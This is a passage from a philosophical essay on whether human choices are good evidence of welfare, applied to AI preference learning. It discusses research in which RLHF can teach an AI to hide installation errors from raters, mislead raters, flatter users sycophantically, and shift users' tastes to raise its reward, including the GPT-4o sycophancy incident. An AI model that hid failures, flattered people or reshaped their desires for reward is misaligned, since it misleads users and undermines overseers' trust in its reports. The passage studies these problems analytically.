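Mill avoids much of this problem because his claim is about what people desire as an end. The problem affects preference learning more, because people often want an AI's answer for what it will do for them. Tax advice is useful only if it is correct, and a computer program only if it runs. But someone who laughs at a joke can hardly be mistaken about whether it amused them. So a choice between two jokes should be better evidence of which one served the reader than a choice between two pieces of tax advice, even if the same person makes both choices with equal care.

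### The informed-desire reply

Sidgwick, Brandt, Griffin and Fumagalli all suggest versions of the same reply, that what counts is what people would want if they had the facts. If the drinker had known the bottle held poison, they would have left it alone, so the case is not a counterexample to the link between desire and welfare.

This is a good defense of a theory of welfare, but it is little help to someone trying to infer welfare from a record of choices, because the people in the record may never have formed the desires they would have if they were informed.

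An observer could try to create the informed desire by telling people the facts before they choose, but this works only if people believe the facts and take them in. A smoker who has read the warning on a thousand packets may still not have done so. The observer also has to know the facts, which is hardest where people most need help.

Another approach is to ask people again after they have seen how things turned out. Their answers can reflect luck as well as what they learned. Someone who declined fire insurance and had no fire may be pleased with the decision, even if the insurance was a good buy. A third approach is to estimate what people believed and correct for it, which requires a model that infers beliefs and desires together.

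### Raters who lack the facts

The simplest problem with feedback on AI outputs is that raters may not know the subject. Suppose one answer wrongly says that two medicines are safe to take together and another warns against it. A rater with no medical training may pick the first because it is clearer. The rater wants the user to be safe, but the reward model learns to give the dangerous answer a higher score.

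Raters can also be wrong about the system they are training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an AI's abilities affected which behaviour they preferred. These beliefs matter when raters compare unfinished attempts at a task. A rater might prefer a shortcut along a cliff because a perfect driver would complete it safely. If the trained system drives imperfectly, that preference could lead it to drive off the cliff.

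### Raters who see only part of what the AI did

A rater who knows the subject well may still not know what the system did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a robot hand. They sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, and gave positive feedback.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. In its model, the rater sees only some of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer whichever attempt has the higher expected value under that belief. The training algorithm wrongly treats the comparisons as if the rater had seen everything, so even with unlimited comparisons it favours whatever behaviour looks best to the rater on average.

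In one example, an AI installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the rater reads. The table gives invented values for this case. A rater who sees no message thinks there is a 10% chance that the installation failed and the AI hid the error, which is worth −6, and a 90% chance that the AI never tried, which is worth 0. The rater therefore gives the empty log an expected value of −0.6.

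| What happened | Actual value | What the rater sees | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | 10 | Success message | 10 |
| Installation failed, error shown | −2 | Error message | −2 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | −6 | Nothing | −0.6 |

Suppose half of all installations succeed. An AI that shows its errors is worth 4 on average, and the rater values it at 4. An AI that hides them is worth only 2, but the rater values it at 4.7, so training teaches the AI to hide errors. The incentive would disappear if the rater were suspicious enough to think an empty log had more than a one in three chance of hiding a failure, because the empty log would then look worse than an error message.

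Lang and colleagues' main result covers any case in which the same events always produce the same observations. If no behaviour both looks best to raters and is truly best, the behaviour that training favours must show at least one of two faults compared with the best behaviour. *Deceptive inflation* means it looks better partly because raters overestimate it more. *Overjustification* means it gives up some real value to stop raters from underestimating it. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with a supervisor and spends all of it describing last week's work in detail. The supervisor is better informed, but they have no time left to plan what to do next.

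Knowing exactly what raters believe does not always solve the problem. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI had set errors to be hidden, so the comparisons can reveal only an average of how much the rater values the two kinds of success. In another of the paper's examples, however, the comparisons are enough to recover what the rater values. When Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm a correct account of the raters' beliefs in four small simulations, it found the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

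The theorem shows that the incentive exists, but not how often real training produces such behaviour. It also doesn't cover cases where the AI itself tells the rater what happened. These cases are now common, since a coding assistant usually finishes by summarizing its own work.

### Raters whom the output misleads

An AI's output can also create the false belief, even without any intention to deceive. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 out of 100 answers are wrong, and that raters notice 14 of the errors and miss 6. Training on their ratings discourages the errors they notice. If it removes 12 of those 14, 8 wrong answers remain, and raters still miss 6 of them. The system gives far fewer wrong answers, but raters now miss 75% of them instead of 30%.

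In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that people approved of a model's answers more often after RLHF, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. People also became worse at recognizing wrong answers. When answering reading questions, for example, the model sometimes invented evidence.

This experiment, which researchers have often cited as a natural case of RLHF going wrong, has serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In one task, which was to answer questions about long stories, the code cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information to find the answer in 86% to 88% of the examples. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could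 not check it against the text.

Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three experimental setups and used a newer model, Llama 3.1. RLHF then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting the reward model. They did not repeat the part of the study with human judges.

Wen and colleagues reply, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that popular training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real raters do not have time to check long documents. The point about hurried raters is fair, but a rater who has three minutes with the story can still catch some errors that a rater without it cannot. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about RLHF when developers run it competently. Neither the original study nor the repaired version used a model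 released after 2024.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, provide better evidence that an output can mislead the people who rate it. They trained one shopping assistant on ratings given straight after each conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulation of how the purchase turned out. A language model simulated the customers during training.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to use the assistants and gave each person a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution. The participants asked an assistant about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and participants gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, which the researchers used as a measure of regret.

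| How the assistant was trained | Rating before learning the facts (out of 5) | Rating after | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| On ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

People rated the two assistants about equally until they learned the facts. A developer with only the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second assistant. In an example from a related model, the version trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

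The simulation helps because its results do not depend on what the assistant told the customer. Exaggerating a product's qualities therefore no longer earns a higher score, even if the simulation is sometimes inaccurate.

The second rating is close to a direct observation of an informed desire. But the researchers could obtain it only because they had assigned each participant a goal and knew which products met it. Real customers bring their own goals, and a developer often doesn't know which products meet them. The models were also small and are now old.

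### Sycophancy in personal advice

A customer eventually finds out whether a screen has 8K resolution, but someone who asks a chatbot whether they treated a friend badly may never find out so clearly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

Cheng and colleagues first tested 11 language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human approval rate was zero by design. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. They also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set involving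 deception, illegality or other harm.

The approval was often indirect. Stanford (2026) describes a user who had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but said it seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. According to Stanford, users could not tell when an AI was being too agreeable, perhaps because it used neutral, academic language.

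Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, people imagined being in one of the forum disputes and read a reply that supported or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot.

The sycophantic replies made people more convinced that they were right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and by 25% in the real ones. They also made people less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who received a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received a sycophantic one.

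People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic models more and were 13% more likely to say they would use them again.

### Why people prefer the replies that mislead them

Someone who wanted only the truth could prefer a sycophantic reply to a critical one, although the more obvious explanation for that preference is that people enjoy praise. In an invented example, a woman who wants only an accurate judgement asks a chatbot about a quarrel in which she was wrong. She starts out 70% sure that she was right. A sycophantic reply would raise this to 85%, so she would think that reply 85% likely to be accurate. A critical reply would lower it to 55%, so she would think that reply only 45% likely to be accurate. She would therefore rate the sycophantic reply much higher.

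In this example, the woman judges the reply using a belief that the reply itself gave her. The more a sycophantic reply misleads her, the more accurate it seems to her, so she prefers it more strongly as it does her more harm. We can't tell from her rating whether she wanted praise or wanted the truth and thought she had it.

Some of Cheng and colleagues' findings suggest that false belief plays a part. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In one experiment, sycophancy had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective. Making the reply warmer and more human did not clearly change its effect on people's judgements, which suggests that its content mattered more than its friendliness.

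Telling people that an AI is sycophantic may not be enough to make their choices reflect informed desires. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which three kinds of warning label, compared with no label, changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them. The woman could be warned that the AI tends to flatter people and still not know whether she was wrong in this quarrel, so she may decide that in her case the praise was deserved.

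### How strong is the evidence of harm?

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. So part of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologize rather than flattery making them less willing. In the third experiment, nobody established who was right in the participants' real conflicts, so some of those who became more confident may have been right. But the sycophantic chatbot would have supported them whether or not they were right, so its support was not a good reason to become more confident.

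The study also measured participants' willingness to repair relationships, which is not the same as their own welfare, since an apology may mainly benefit the other person. People probably tend to be better off if they can see their own mistakes and keep their friends, but the experiments did not follow participants to find out.

Shaoshuai Meng replied to the study in *Science* in July 2026 with a letter titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect, and calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on user preferences. But in passages quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng questions the comparison with people, because online commenters and experts may not respond as people do in ordinary social life, where people also flatter each other. Meng adds that less sycophantic systems might seem less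 empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

In their published response, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human baseline is ideal, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outsider. They chose strangers with no stake in the dispute as their baseline because many users expect AI to be neutral. They got similar results with paid online workers instead of Reddit users. They leave open whether close friends would agree with the user more or less often than strangers do.

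Meng's objection affects how we should interpret the 49% figure, but not the three experiments, which compared two kinds of AI reply. The figure also describes an older generation of models, and current ones may be more or less sycophantic.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model more sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

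The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, as well as changes to the use of memory and more recent data. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believes the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

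The ratings were one of several suspected causes, and OpenAI's account does not include a test that separates their effects. OpenAI also says the ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. That may be true in general, but users can also give a thumbs-down to criticism they deserve.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated evaluations also looked good, although none specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

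The user tests may have correctly measured what people liked. But a user who receives praise for a business plan cannot tell whether the model would have praised a much worse plan just as warmly. If it would have, the praise is not evidence that the plan is good, and a user who knew this might have rated the answer differently.

OpenAI said in its first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when users later discover the error, as when the business fails and its owner remembers the advice. It will help less when someone never learns that an apology would have saved a friendship, because they may stay satisfied with the chatbot's advice for years.

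## What if people have learned to want less?

A person can know the relevant facts, have no trouble with self-control, and still want very little because life has never offered them much. Philosophers call a desire *adaptive* when someone has formed it, or let it weaken, in response to what is available. Suppose a woman takes no interest in a well-paid trade because nobody around her has ever imagined a woman doing it. Her choices may accurately reflect her desires, but we can doubt that those desires are a good guide to what would make her life go well.

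### Elster's fox

In an old fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the story to raise a problem for utilitarians who judge policies by how far they satisfy people's wants. By that measure, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps him away from the grapes, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor justification for keeping him away.

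Elster defined adaptive preferences narrowly. As Martha Nussbaum explains in *Women and Human Development* (2000), the person must have wanted the thing at first, and the change must happen without their control or awareness. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the change is a reaction to the discomfort of wanting what one can't have. People who deliberately train themselves to want less, as the Stoics recommended, don't have adaptive preferences in this sense, and neither do people who try grapes and find they dislike them. Elster thought that a change of desire based on experience usually lasts, while an adaptive one reverses when circumstances do. Someone who prefers the city whenever they live in the city, and the country whenever they live in the country, has probably adapted to each.

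### Deprivation without complaint

The economist Amartya Sen was interested in people who had never had the chance to want something. One of his examples is a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, which covered many widows and widowers near Calcutta. The widows tended to be especially short of food and health care, yet Nussbaum reports that only 2.5% of them rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 45.6% of the widowers. Sen concluded that people who quietly accept deprivation express less dissatisfaction, and that a policy based on satisfaction therefore treats their deprivation as unimportant.

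We can't tell from the survey how much of the gap came from resignation among the widows. Nussbaum points out that privileged people may complain more than usual after losing the person who looked after them, and the widowers may have done so.

Nussbaum adds cases from her own conversations in India. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and could not be promoted. Her husband spent his wages on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. She didn't protest or spend time wishing for another arrangement. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met women who had been severely malnourished and had lacked reliable clean water, but had not thought of themselves as malnourished or of their conditions as unhealthy. After a government programme to raise awareness, they were demanding clean water, electricity and a health visitor,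 and did not want to return to their old way of life.

The villagers' case partly involves false belief, since they were wrong about their own health. Jayamma's is closer to pure adaptation. She knew what the kiln paid but, according to Nussbaum, lacked the idea that she had a right to equal pay. But she could also have kept silent out of realism, because she was sure that nothing would change.

### Mill on women's wishes

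In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), published eight years after *Utilitarianism*, Mill addressed the objection that women accepted men's authority voluntarily. He replied that many did not. Thousands had petitioned for the vote, and others kept quiet because a wife who complained of ill-treatment usually suffered more of it.

Mill then argued that even sincere acceptance proves little. Men, he wrote, wanted "not a forced slave but a willing one", and used the whole force of education to make women willing. Women learned from childhood that the ideal woman was submissive and that their duty was to live for others. He compared the result to a tree grown half in a steam bath and half in snow, whose owners believe it grew that way by itself.

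Mill wrote that the universality of a custom "affords in this case no presumption" in its favour. He had said almost exactly the same about habit in *Utilitarianism*. He was willing to let general opinion count against him "unless I can show that my judge has been tampered with". Philosophers would now call this an undercutting defeater, meaning a reason to doubt that general opinion is good evidence on the question.

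Mill thought the general adoption of men's authority would have been some sign that it was best if societies had tried several arrangements, including equality, and settled on it after comparing them. Nobody had made that comparison. Similarly, when marriage is a woman's only respectable way to make a living, her marrying does not show that she finds marriage attractive. Mill called this Hobson's choice, "that or none".

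This argument fits Mill's earlier claim that desire is evidence of what is good, but it is harder to reconcile with his claim that desire is the *sole* evidence. Nussbaum thinks he criticizes women's adapted wishes by appealing to ideals of liberty and equality. She adds that he ties those ideals to desire, because he expects people who have tried both liberty and its absence to prefer liberty. If he can rely on that comparison alone, he is still using desires as evidence, but giving more weight to the desires of people who have experienced both.

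### Why adapted desire is harder to detect

When a choice comes from addiction or a false belief, the person's other behavior can reveal the problem. Some people who overuse their phones set limits on themselves, and customers who learn that their new screen lacks 8K resolution may return it. Someone with an adapted desire may show no such sign. The desire can be stable and sincere, the person can know every fact an observer could supply, and they may approve of the desire on reflection. They may also never regret their choices, a possibility Sidgwick noticed in people whose desires change permanently.

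Adaptation doesn't weaken all the evidence equally. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of the people who would benefit from a certain kind of work want it, and 20% of those who wouldn't benefit want it too. Wanting the work then favours the view that a person would benefit by 4 to 1, and not wanting it favours the opposite view by 4 to 1. Now suppose that society closes this work to them, and nine out of ten people who wanted it in each group stop wanting it. The shares who want it fall to 8% and 2%.

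If someone still wants the work, that is as strong evidence as before that it would benefit them, because 8% of the people it would benefit want it, compared with 2% of the people it wouldn't. But not wanting it is now almost no evidence that it wouldn't benefit them, because 92% of the people it would benefit don't want it, compared with 98% of the people it wouldn't, a ratio of only about 1.07 to 1. So when people have adapted to having little, we can still learn a lot from what they want, but very little from what they don't ask for.

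### Is adaptation itself the fault?

Nussbaum objects that Elster condemns too many changes in what people want. Children who want to fly like birds give up the wish and are probably better off without it. Nussbaum herself wanted as a child to be the best opera singer in the world, and most people with such ambitions adjust them to what they can achieve. These changes resemble the fox's, but we don't usually regret or try to reverse them.

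Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the standard examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, the reason can't be that they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are problematic. The philosopher Donald Bruckner likewise defends many adaptive preferences as fully rational, and would separate the worthy ones from the unworthy by how the person judges them.

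Dorsey's claim seems right, and it fits the evidential reading of Mill. People who grow up by the sea often come to love sailing, and sailing may be good for them partly because they have come to love it. Their desire to sail and the benefit they get from it have developed together, so the desire is still a good sign of the benefit. Adaptation weakens the evidence only when people's desires follow what is available whether or not it is good for them.

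Disability shows what can go wrong if we treat adaptation as a fault in itself. Many people with disabilities say that their lives are good, and outsiders sometimes dismiss this as an adaptive preference. Philosophers such as Elizabeth Barnes have resisted this dismissal. Outsiders who dismiss what a disabled person says have usually already assumed that disability makes a life worse, which is what the person disputes. They also generally lack the person's knowledge of what that life is like.

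Mill's test, which asks people who have tried both alternatives, would give particular weight to someone who became disabled as an adult. A sceptic can answer that this person has had years to adapt, and that the women in Andhra Pradesh may likewise have just become used to clean water. People who have experienced a life have also had time to adapt to it, so if we discount everyone who might have adapted, we discount nearly everyone who knows what that life is like.

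### Telling healthy adjustment from loss

Several philosophers have looked for a test that does not rely on a view about which things are good. In *Sour Grapes and Character Planning*, Bovens (1992) argues that people who deliberately reshape their desires end up with coherent preferences, while people with sour grapes do not. For example, a man who fails to get a job may decide that he never wanted it, while still wanting everything the job would have given him. Such incoherence is a useful sign of sour grapes, but looking for it won't detect lifelong adaptation, because someone who was taught throughout their upbringing to want less may have coherent preferences.

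Under a test Elster proposed, necessity can't have shaped people's desire to do something if they are free either to do it or not. But people can keep a desire they formed before they became free. For example, women who grew up when a profession was closed to them may go on avoiding it for decades after it opens.

Relying on the person's own appraisal, as Bruckner suggests, respects their judgement and doesn't second-guess the former opera hopeful who is now happy. Mill's account of education suggests that this approach will fail when the same teaching has shaped both the desires and the appraisal. If moral teaching has convinced a woman that submission is her duty, she will approve of her submissive desires when she reflects on them.

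Richard Brandt's *cognitive psychotherapy* is the most ambitious of these proposals. People repeatedly and vividly consider the relevant facts, with no pressure from authority and no value-laden language. The desires that survive count as rational. One of Brandt's examples is a wealthy man who grew up poor and still buys second-hand clothes and eats stale bread, making his family miserable. Brandt expected this exaggerated desire to save would weaken once the man understood where it came from.

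Nussbaum replies that we can't call the desire exaggerated without some idea of how much a person ought to care about money. She raises a similar difficulty about desires we get from our culture and would not have developed from experience alone. Brandt wanted to remove some of these, such as an aversion to marrying people of another race. But a child without any moral education might also lack an aversion to cruelty, and nobody wants to remove that aversion.

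Her own solution is a list of central human capabilities, which are things every person should be able to do or be, such as being adequately nourished and safe from violence. By that standard, giving up clean water is a loss but giving up opera stardom isn't. Because all of Sen's examples concern basic goods, she thinks he relies on a similar standard without stating it. In a book on adaptive preferences and women's empowerment, Serene Khader similarly argues that the preferences to worry about are those that conflict with a person's basic flourishing and that formed under conditions unfavourable to it.

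Nussbaum thinks the villagers' approval of the changes matters, and that respecting people includes giving weight to what they want. Her list aims to give people opportunities without requiring that they use them. She is mainly asking which principles belong in a constitution, and a short list of basic goods may be enough for that.

The tests that avoid a standard of the good can sort some cases, but we need at least a modest standard to explain why it is worse to stop wanting clean water than to stop wanting to fly. Hausman's platitudes about health and enjoyment would be enough for the case of clean water, but we could not use them to decide whether a woman who has given up the idea of a career in favour of her family has lost something or found what suits her.

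### Three people with the same record

Some recent papers apply these ideas to AI. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) draws on Sen and Nussbaum to argue that people's choices reflect adaptation and power as well as welfare. It therefore proposes judging an AI system partly by whether people have meaningful options and can revise their aims. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that a system aligned with a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. Both papers offer arguments rather than measurements, and nobody seems to have estimated how much adapted desire there is in the data used to train AI systems, or how much it affects their behavior.

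We can still work out what a learning system would do with adapted desires. Imagine a service that recommends short training courses in catering, bookkeeping and electrical work. Three women have each taken three courses through it, and none has chosen electrical work.

| | Why she never chooses electrical work | What might change her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | The service has never shown her the course | Seeing it on the list |
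| Joan | She wants it, but expects the college to refuse her | A guaranteed place |
| Nadia | She wanted it at school, but stopped wanting it years ago | Perhaps trying it, perhaps nothing |

If the service stores only the courses they took, the three women look the same. Nussbaum describes a real case like Joan's. Vasanti stayed in an abusive marriage for years, although she believed all along that the abuse was bad and wanted it to end. Someone who knew only that she stayed could not have told her apart from a woman who no longer minded.

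### Reading an unavailable option as a rejected one

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a learner is wrong about which options a person had. In its opening example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. One has flashy packaging, costs more and holds fewer peanuts. The customer notices only that pack and buys it. A robot that thinks she considered both packs will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

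The mistake comes from the choice model. With more than two options, the standard formula gives each option a weight, which is the exponential of its score, and predicts:

P(choosing an option) = weight of that option / total weight of all options on the menu

The total depends on what was on the menu, so a learner with the wrong menu draws the wrong conclusion from the same choice.

Suppose that catering and bookkeeping each have a weight of 1 for Ruth. The learner starts with even odds that she is keen on electrical work, with a weight of 8, or uninterested in it, with a weight of 0.5. She then chooses catering.

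| What the learner assumes | P(catering) if she is keen | P(catering) if she is uninterested | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three courses were on the list | 1/10 = 0.1 | 1/2.5 = 0.4 | 4 |
| Electrical work was missing | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1 |

After three such choices, a learner that wrongly assumes she saw a full list gives odds of 64 to 1 that Ruth is uninterested in electrical work. The correct odds are still 1 to 1, because she has never had a chance to show whether she wants it. The service will then be even less likely to offer her the course, so she will have no opportunity to correct the mistake.

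A learner can even conclude the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who could choose only between two bad routes through lava and took the slightly better one. The robot's model wrongly included shorter routes with less lava among the options, so the robot inferred that the person liked long walks and lava. In the same way, a system that watched Jayamma at the brick kiln and assumed she could have worked anywhere would infer that she liked heavy work and low pay.

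Freedman and colleagues simulated five ways in which the robot's assumed menu could differ from the person's real one. For every type of error, the median loss was zero, usually because the robot's beliefs didn't change enough to alter its behaviour. The average loss was by far the highest when the robot's menu included a best option that the person lacked and left out some options that the person had. The researchers suggest that designers should err towards assuming a large menu. On average, this helped slightly when the best option was open to the person, but it wasn't open to people like Ruth and Jayamma. The simulations used small grid worlds and mostly random menus, so they show that these errors can happen but not how often they do.

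Recommender researchers call this problem *exposure bias*. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) explains that users can interact only with items the system shows them, so a missing click may mean the user never saw the item rather than that they weren't interested. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026) makes the same point about unopened academic ebooks, which readers may never have come across.

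Comparisons between two chatbot answers are less prone to this error, because developers know which two answers the rater saw. But if both answers help a tenant write a polite letter about a rent increase, and neither mentions that the increase is illegal, the choice between them can't show that the tenant would have preferred an answer that did.

### What a wider menu can repair

Ruth's case has a fairly simple remedy. If the service records what it showed her, it can use the correct menu in the formula and return to even odds. It then has to offer her the course to find out what she wants. She will choose it 80% of the time if she is keen and only 20% of the time if she is uninterested, so if she chose electrical work three times, the odds that she is keen would be 64 to 1.

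Methods that account for which options people were shown help in practice. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) reports earlier research in which such models reduced two forms of exposure bias. One arises when a system shows some items more often than others, and the other when an item tends to appear beside unusually popular or unpopular alternatives. The paper adds that even a method whose final rankings don't depend on what users saw may not find the true ranking, because other biases can remain.

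Joan's case is one of them, because she has already seen the course and passed over it. Suppose the course is worth 10 to her, the effort and embarrassment of applying subtract 2, and she thinks she has a 10% chance of getting in. Applying then has a perceived value of 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, so she doesn't apply. A learner that assumes she expected to get in will infer that the course is worth less than 2 to her. *Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure* (2025) argues more generally that users may be interested in items they saw and ignored, so systems shouldn't automatically count those items as dislikes.

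The service can correct Joan if she is wrong about her chances, but if she is right, only a change in the college's behaviour will help. With a guaranteed place, applying would be worth 8 to her, and she would apply.

Neither remedy will necessarily change Nadia's choices. She can see the course, believe in the guaranteed place and still choose catering three times. The learner will again compute odds of 64 to 1 that she is uninterested in electrical work, and this time it will be right. The developer makes a mistake only by going on to infer that the work would not be good for her, because she might have lost interest in it whether or not it would be.

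Wider options sometimes revive a desire. Nussbaum quotes Lila Datania, a vegetable vendor in Ahmedabad who made videos for other self-employed women, as saying that poor women who saw women like themselves employed as health workers gained confidence that they could learn the work too. The villagers in Andhra Pradesh also came to want clean water, which they had not missed before. But their programme set out to change how they saw their situation, so we can't tell whether an offer of clean water would have been enough by itself. Anyone who sets out to change people's desires also risks merely replacing one outside influence with another.

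A fourth woman, Clare, has never enjoyed practical work. She sees the same list as Nadia, has the same guaranteed place and makes the same choices. Nadia's history gives us a reason to distrust her indifference, and we have no such reason to distrust Clare's, but the service has no record of what Nadia wanted at school. Even a record would not show that she ought to become an electrician, because she may have given up the idea as sensibly as Nussbaum gave up opera. Mill thought that the only way to find out what people can do is for them to try, and the service could offer both women a free day of electrical work. If Nadia enjoys it, the service will have learned something, but if she doesn't, it still won't know whether the work never suited her or one day was too short to undo what she had learned over many years.

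## What if the system changes the desires it learns from?

The course service did not contribute to Nadia's loss of interest in electrical work. Suppose instead that it had offered her catering courses for years because she tended to accept them, and that these offers had led her to want catering. Each new choice of catering would seem to confirm the service's estimate of what she wanted, even though the service had helped produce that desire.

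In *Utilitarianism*, Mill appeals to desires his readers already have, and asking about those desires doesn't change them. A deployed AI system can change the desires that its developers later count as evidence. Mill came closest to discussing this problem in his remarks on women's education in *The Subjection of Women*.

A system can change people's desires and still read them correctly. If a thermometer caused fevers, its readings would be accurate, but a doctor couldn't use them to find out whether the patient had been ill beforehand. Similarly, a record of choices can correctly show what someone now wants but be of little use in judging whether it is good for them.

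*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes a feedback loop in recommender systems. What the system shows people affects what they do, and what they do becomes its next training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models a similar loop for generative AI. A model's outputs shape people's preferences, people keep the outputs they prefer, and developers retrain the model on those outputs.

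### Galbraith's demons and Hayek's novels

Economists argued about manufactured wants long before recommender systems existed. In *The Dependence Effect*, John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. If the demons arrive on their own, we should applaud any effort to find him the goods. But if he cultivated the demons himself, and satisfying his desires makes them more active, he might wonder whether to look for more goods or get rid of some of the demons.

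Galbraith thought that producers in rich countries cultivate the wants that their goods satisfy. They do this directly through advertising, and indirectly because people come to want what their neighbours buy. He concluded that we can't defend production by pointing to the wants it satisfies if production also creates those wants. People may be no better off at a higher level of output, because they also want more.

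Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, agreed that most of our wants come from outside us but denied that this makes them unimportant. He wrote that our innate wants are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn nearly all the others from the people around us. Nobody wanted novels before somebody had written one. Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him, and schools deliberately try to give children a taste for literature. If wants that come from outside were unimportant, he argued, literature would be worthless.

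Hayek is right that a learned want can be as real and as important as an innate one. But Galbraith is still partly right. If a company creates a want in someone and then satisfies it, the satisfaction alone doesn't show that the person is better off than if they had never had the want. We think readers gain from learning to love novels because of what novels give them, not because reading satisfies a want that a teacher created.

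Hayek also conceded in 1961 that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thought this was impossible, because each producer competes with many others and consumers also copy one another. His concession matters more now, because a personal assistant that someone consults all day, and through which they hear about most other products and opinions, comes closer to having that power than any soap manufacturer did. We would need experiments to find out how much closer.

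### Why a change of taste can pay

A system trained for future approval can raise its score by satisfying people's tastes better, or by giving them tastes that are easier to satisfy. Suppose a service picks one video each evening for a man called Tom and receives his rating as its reward. At first, Tom rates woodwork videos 6 and celebrity gossip 2. After an evening of gossip, he acquires a taste for it, and from then on rates gossip 12 and woodwork 3.

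Over two evenings, woodwork scores 6 + 6 = 12 and gossip scores 2 + 12 = 14, so training for the two-evening total favours gossip. Changing Tom's taste lowers the score by 4 points on the first evening, when he still prefers woodwork, and raises it by 6 on every evening after that. By his original taste, two evenings of gossip would score only 4 in total.

This can happen without anyone intending it, because the training algorithm only has to try gossip often enough to detect that it raises the total. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which argues for fitting AI systems to individual users, warns of a deliberate version that it calls "preference laundering". A company's aims gradually become the user's own wishes, so the system appears to serve the user when it carries them out.

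### Eight ways to judge a changing person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a general framework for cases like Tom's. Standard reinforcement learning uses one fixed reward function. Their version adds the person's *cognitive state*, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person rates an outcome. The system's actions can change this state as well as the outside world. A plan's total score is then:

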